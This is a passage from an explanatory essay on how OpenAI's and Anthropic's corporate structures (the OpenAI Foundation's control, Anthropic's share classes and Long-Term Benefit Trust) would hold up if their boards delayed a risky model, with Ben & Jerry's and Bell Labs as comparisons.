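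The cap would have shared out the profits from an enormous success. Until investors reached it, though, they gained from higher profits just as ordinary shareholders would, so it did little to change what they wanted. Any protection from commercial pressure had to come from the board. According to Fried and Reiter, the directors appear to have had no duty except to the mission, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

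Four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, the researchers Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Press reports suggested that they also thought he was releasing products too quickly, though Fried and Reiter say the directors may have had other motives.

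Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return, while Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On November 20, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. The board soon gave in, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down.

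None of the investors could outvote OpenAI's board, but they got their way because Microsoft was ready to hire nearly all the employees, which could have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff. The directors had also weakened their case by giving no example in their public statement of what Altman had concealed. Employees might have reacted differently to evidence of a specific danger.

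Fried and Reiter think the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later founded competing companies.

### How OpenAI lost the cap but kept the nonprofit in charge

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The plan would remove the cap on investors' returns and leave the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. It seems to have been partly a response to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on the cap's removal. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion round three months later.

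But OpenAI needed the consent of two state attorneys general before the nonprofit could give up control. Delaware's attorney general had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because it did much of its work there. The threat to withhold money had ended the cap, but after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

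OpenAI completed this recapitalization, a reorganization of who owns and controls its shares, on October 28, 2025. Fried and Reiter give the resulting stakes.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI | Power over its board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the renamed nonprofit) | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | 27% | Votes with the other outside holders |
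| Other investors, current and former employees | 47% | By a two-thirds vote, the outside holders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year |

The OpenAI Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake. Investors in OpenAI's March 2026 round received 14.3 percent of the company, which would have cut the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to about 22 percent if it received no new shares. The Foundation can still elect the board through a single special share.

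The attorneys general also required a majority of independent directors. When deciding safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Foundation committee can order safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. This committee is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, whose advice OpenAI's executives can override.

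These are strong powers, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so OpenAI largely supervises itself. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected the current board. The attorneys general could step in if the directors neglected the mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt they would have the will, means or political clout to do so effectively.

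Investors may also ask for more. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026 but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

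Elon Musk, who helped found the OpenAI nonprofit and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had broken a founding agreement. He dropped the case in June and filed a similar one in August. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, Gioino reports, although former directors had testified that Altman misled them. The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place. It is unclear who else could sue to enforce OpenAI's mission, so the attorneys general remain the most important outside check.

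### Anthropic's five classes of shares

OpenAI had to adapt a nonprofit to investors' demands, while Anthropic could design its structure more freely. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". The table combines the prospectus's description of that structure with details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

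| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
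| N | Mostly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The general vote covers most questions that shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. In such a vote, the founders would outvote all the public shareholders combined. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules on independent directors.

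The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If all seven do so, they will own about 2 percent of the company and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

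The trust is supposed to represent the mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the five trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they have no stake in the company's profits. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic picked the original group. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors, rising to three with time or as the company raised money. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats.

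Anthropic's trustees cannot order the company to delay a model. Under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). They influence the company by advising it and choosing directors. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. OpenAI's Foundation can veto certain major transactions, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors.

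Investors used to have more power on Anthropic's board. Under an earlier charter, some decisions could require consent from either the investors' own director or 61 percent of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57 percent of the seven-member board, so they needed another vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, although an unpublished agreement probably gave the investors' director some other powers.

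### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic gave its stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. Its legal advisers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The advisers called this a "failsafe", while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the majority when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026.

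An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found part of the answer in an old version of the charter, under which changing the trust's provisions required a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October.

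The override began as protection for investors, but the listing seems to have given insiders control of it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they need others to reach a supermajority, but public shareholders, with at most 49.9 percent, could not reach one without them. How much the trust can resist the insiders depends on the size of the vote they need.

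The experience of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows why a company might want such a switch. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two agreed on a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

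Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. In late 2025 the new parent imposed term limits that removed three of the independent directors, and the others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors have challenged the changes in court. Fried and Reiter conclude that people who are accountable to no one can hurt both investors and their own cause. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

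Ben & Jerry's also suggests that a rich parent and a protective contract might not be enough to keep an AI lab safe. Unilever tolerated the directors for two decades, until they made a decision that cost it a great deal. But the dispute at Ben & Jerry's and one failed dismissal at OpenAI are slim evidence for a general rule. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, including Anthropic, that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed directors or trustees whose mission sharply conflicts with profit.

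Jesse Fried expects the override to make Anthropic's trustees give way when investors strongly object to their plans. That could prevent necessary decisions as well as reckless ones. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use the override if humanity were at risk. But people would probably disagree about the danger, and those who stood to lose money from a delay would have a reason to doubt it.

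### If OpenAI's board delayed a model for a year

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would be very profitable, but its tests suggest the model could help someone cause a disaster. The directors vote to hold it back for a year while researchers work on safeguards.

Shareholders could do little about the delay by voting. Removing a third of the directors would take two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation, or about 49 percent of the whole company at the October 2025 stakes, and the Foundation could then appoint replacements who also favored the delay. A lawsuit would also be unlikely to succeed, because OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore profit on questions of safety and protects them from liability when they do. If the directors abandoned the delay, the Foundation's safety committee could still block the release.

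Money would be a much bigger problem. If OpenAI lost a quarter of its revenue during the delay because customers moved to competitors' newer models, and its costs stayed the same, its losses would grow by $12.5 billion at its present revenue of $50 billion a year. That is more than the $11 billion it received from investors in November 2026. OpenAI had to settle for a smaller round that fall when its revenue merely stopped growing for two months. Investors would probably ask for a much lower price during a yearlong delay, or want assurances that it would end soon.

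Employees could also leave, as they threatened to in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and many startups want to hire these employees, so they would not need Microsoft to take them all together. Fried and Reiter think that directors may hesitate to stop a project if its engineers can take it elsewhere. The directors would also know that competitors might soon release something similar, which would reduce the public benefit of waiting.

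OpenAI's board could therefore order the delay and probably enforce it for some months. To keep it up for a year, the directors would need enough cash, the staff's support and a chief executive willing to carry it out. The board dismissed Altman once, and he returned with more influence over it than before, so a delay he opposed would be much harder to sustain.

### If Anthropic's board delayed a model for a year

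At Anthropic, the same decision would depend first on who sat on the board. According to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, after the director Jay Kreps resigned in May. If the trust's three remaining directors had voted for a delay and the other three board members against it, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie under the charter then in force.

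With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others, but they might not vote together or side with the trustees. In April, Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, among the trust's choices, while loops infers that ordinary shareholders elected her. If Fried and Reiter are right, the majority meant to be independent of investors included one of the company's largest individual shareholders.

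If the founders supported the delay, hardly anyone could stop it. Public shareholders would lose any general vote, and Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes. A shareholder could sue, but Delaware courts leave such decisions to the directors of a public benefit corporation if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some sensible person might agree with. Anthropic's directors may put safety before profit, but the company's charter has no rule like OpenAI's that requires it.

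If the founders opposed the delay, the trustees could replace any of their directors who gave way to the founders. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust, and employees' votes would matter a great deal. A long delay would lower the value of employees' shares, but many may have joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety. Nobody has yet tested how they would choose.

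Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than OpenAI. A quarter of its annualized revenue of $81 billion is about $20 billion, or 8 percent of the roughly $240 billion it held after the listing. Its suppliers would still expect their minimum payments, and Google could postpone part of its promised funding if Anthropic missed its revenue targets. The share price would probably fall at once, making it more expensive to keep researchers and raise more money. But Anthropic would not need new investors within the year, so its cash would protect the decision from investors at least as well as its share classes would.

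That protection weakens over time. Anthropic signed its compute contracts expecting to keep selling better models, and the payments it can't avoid exceed its cash. A board that wanted to wait three years would probably have to renegotiate with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies have no vote on the delay, but they could set terms for relaxing the contracts.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

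Popular AI notes that the votes that could protect Anthropic's long-term research from impatient shareholders also leave decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group.

Some evidence suggests that investors needn't fear limits on their control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with unequal voting rights have done well since 1980. Their shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, according to Lichtenberg, while those of technology companies with one class of stock trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are eager to buy, so the companies that have them may have been more promising from the start. High shareholder returns also don't show that a company kept to a public mission.

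Losing the shareholders' check on the founders probably does little harm to safety. Most shareholders would use their votes to ask for more profit, so taking away their power makes a costly delay easier. Safety requires someone else who can stop the founders when they want to release a model too soon. At Anthropic, only the trust has that role inside the company, and the founders need only employees' help to overrule it.

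The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares reduces their personal interest in a higher share price, but they may also keep going because they want to stay ahead of OpenAI or believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads. A founder who holds that belief could release a dangerous model without any pressure from investors, and shareholders who noticed the mistake could not vote the founders out.

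The trustees might notice it if they have the right expertise. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research center. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees can question executives and hire advisers, but they may find it hard to reject the founders' technical judgment about a new model.

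Founder control therefore protects the mission from investors as long as the founders want to protect it, but it does less to protect the mission from the founders. Anthropic would protect the mission better if it let the trustees stop a release directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can, and required their consent to any change in the trust. Investors might then pay less for the shares, and the founders would have to accept the trustees' veto.

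### What Bell Labs had instead

Bell Labs had no trust to limit its owners' control. AT&T and Western Electric owned it and could order it to drop a project, as AT&T did with magnetic recording. Its scientists had freedom because their managers allowed it and telephone subscribers paid for it. If those managers had wanted to hold back a profitable invention for the public's sake, AT&T could have overruled them.

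The outside checks on Bell Labs came from government, mainly the California commission that reviewed its projects and the federal lawyers who won the 1956 patent decree. These officials were protecting telephone customers and competitors rather than looking for dangerous inventions, but they did not need AT&T's permission to act.

The attorneys general have a little of that power over OpenAI, though they do not review its spending every year as a utility commission would. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it did not have to accept similar conditions. As a public benefit corporation, it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results. California could stop Pacific from charging customers for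 an expense the company failed to justify, but no regulator has a comparable power if Anthropic's report is unconvincing.
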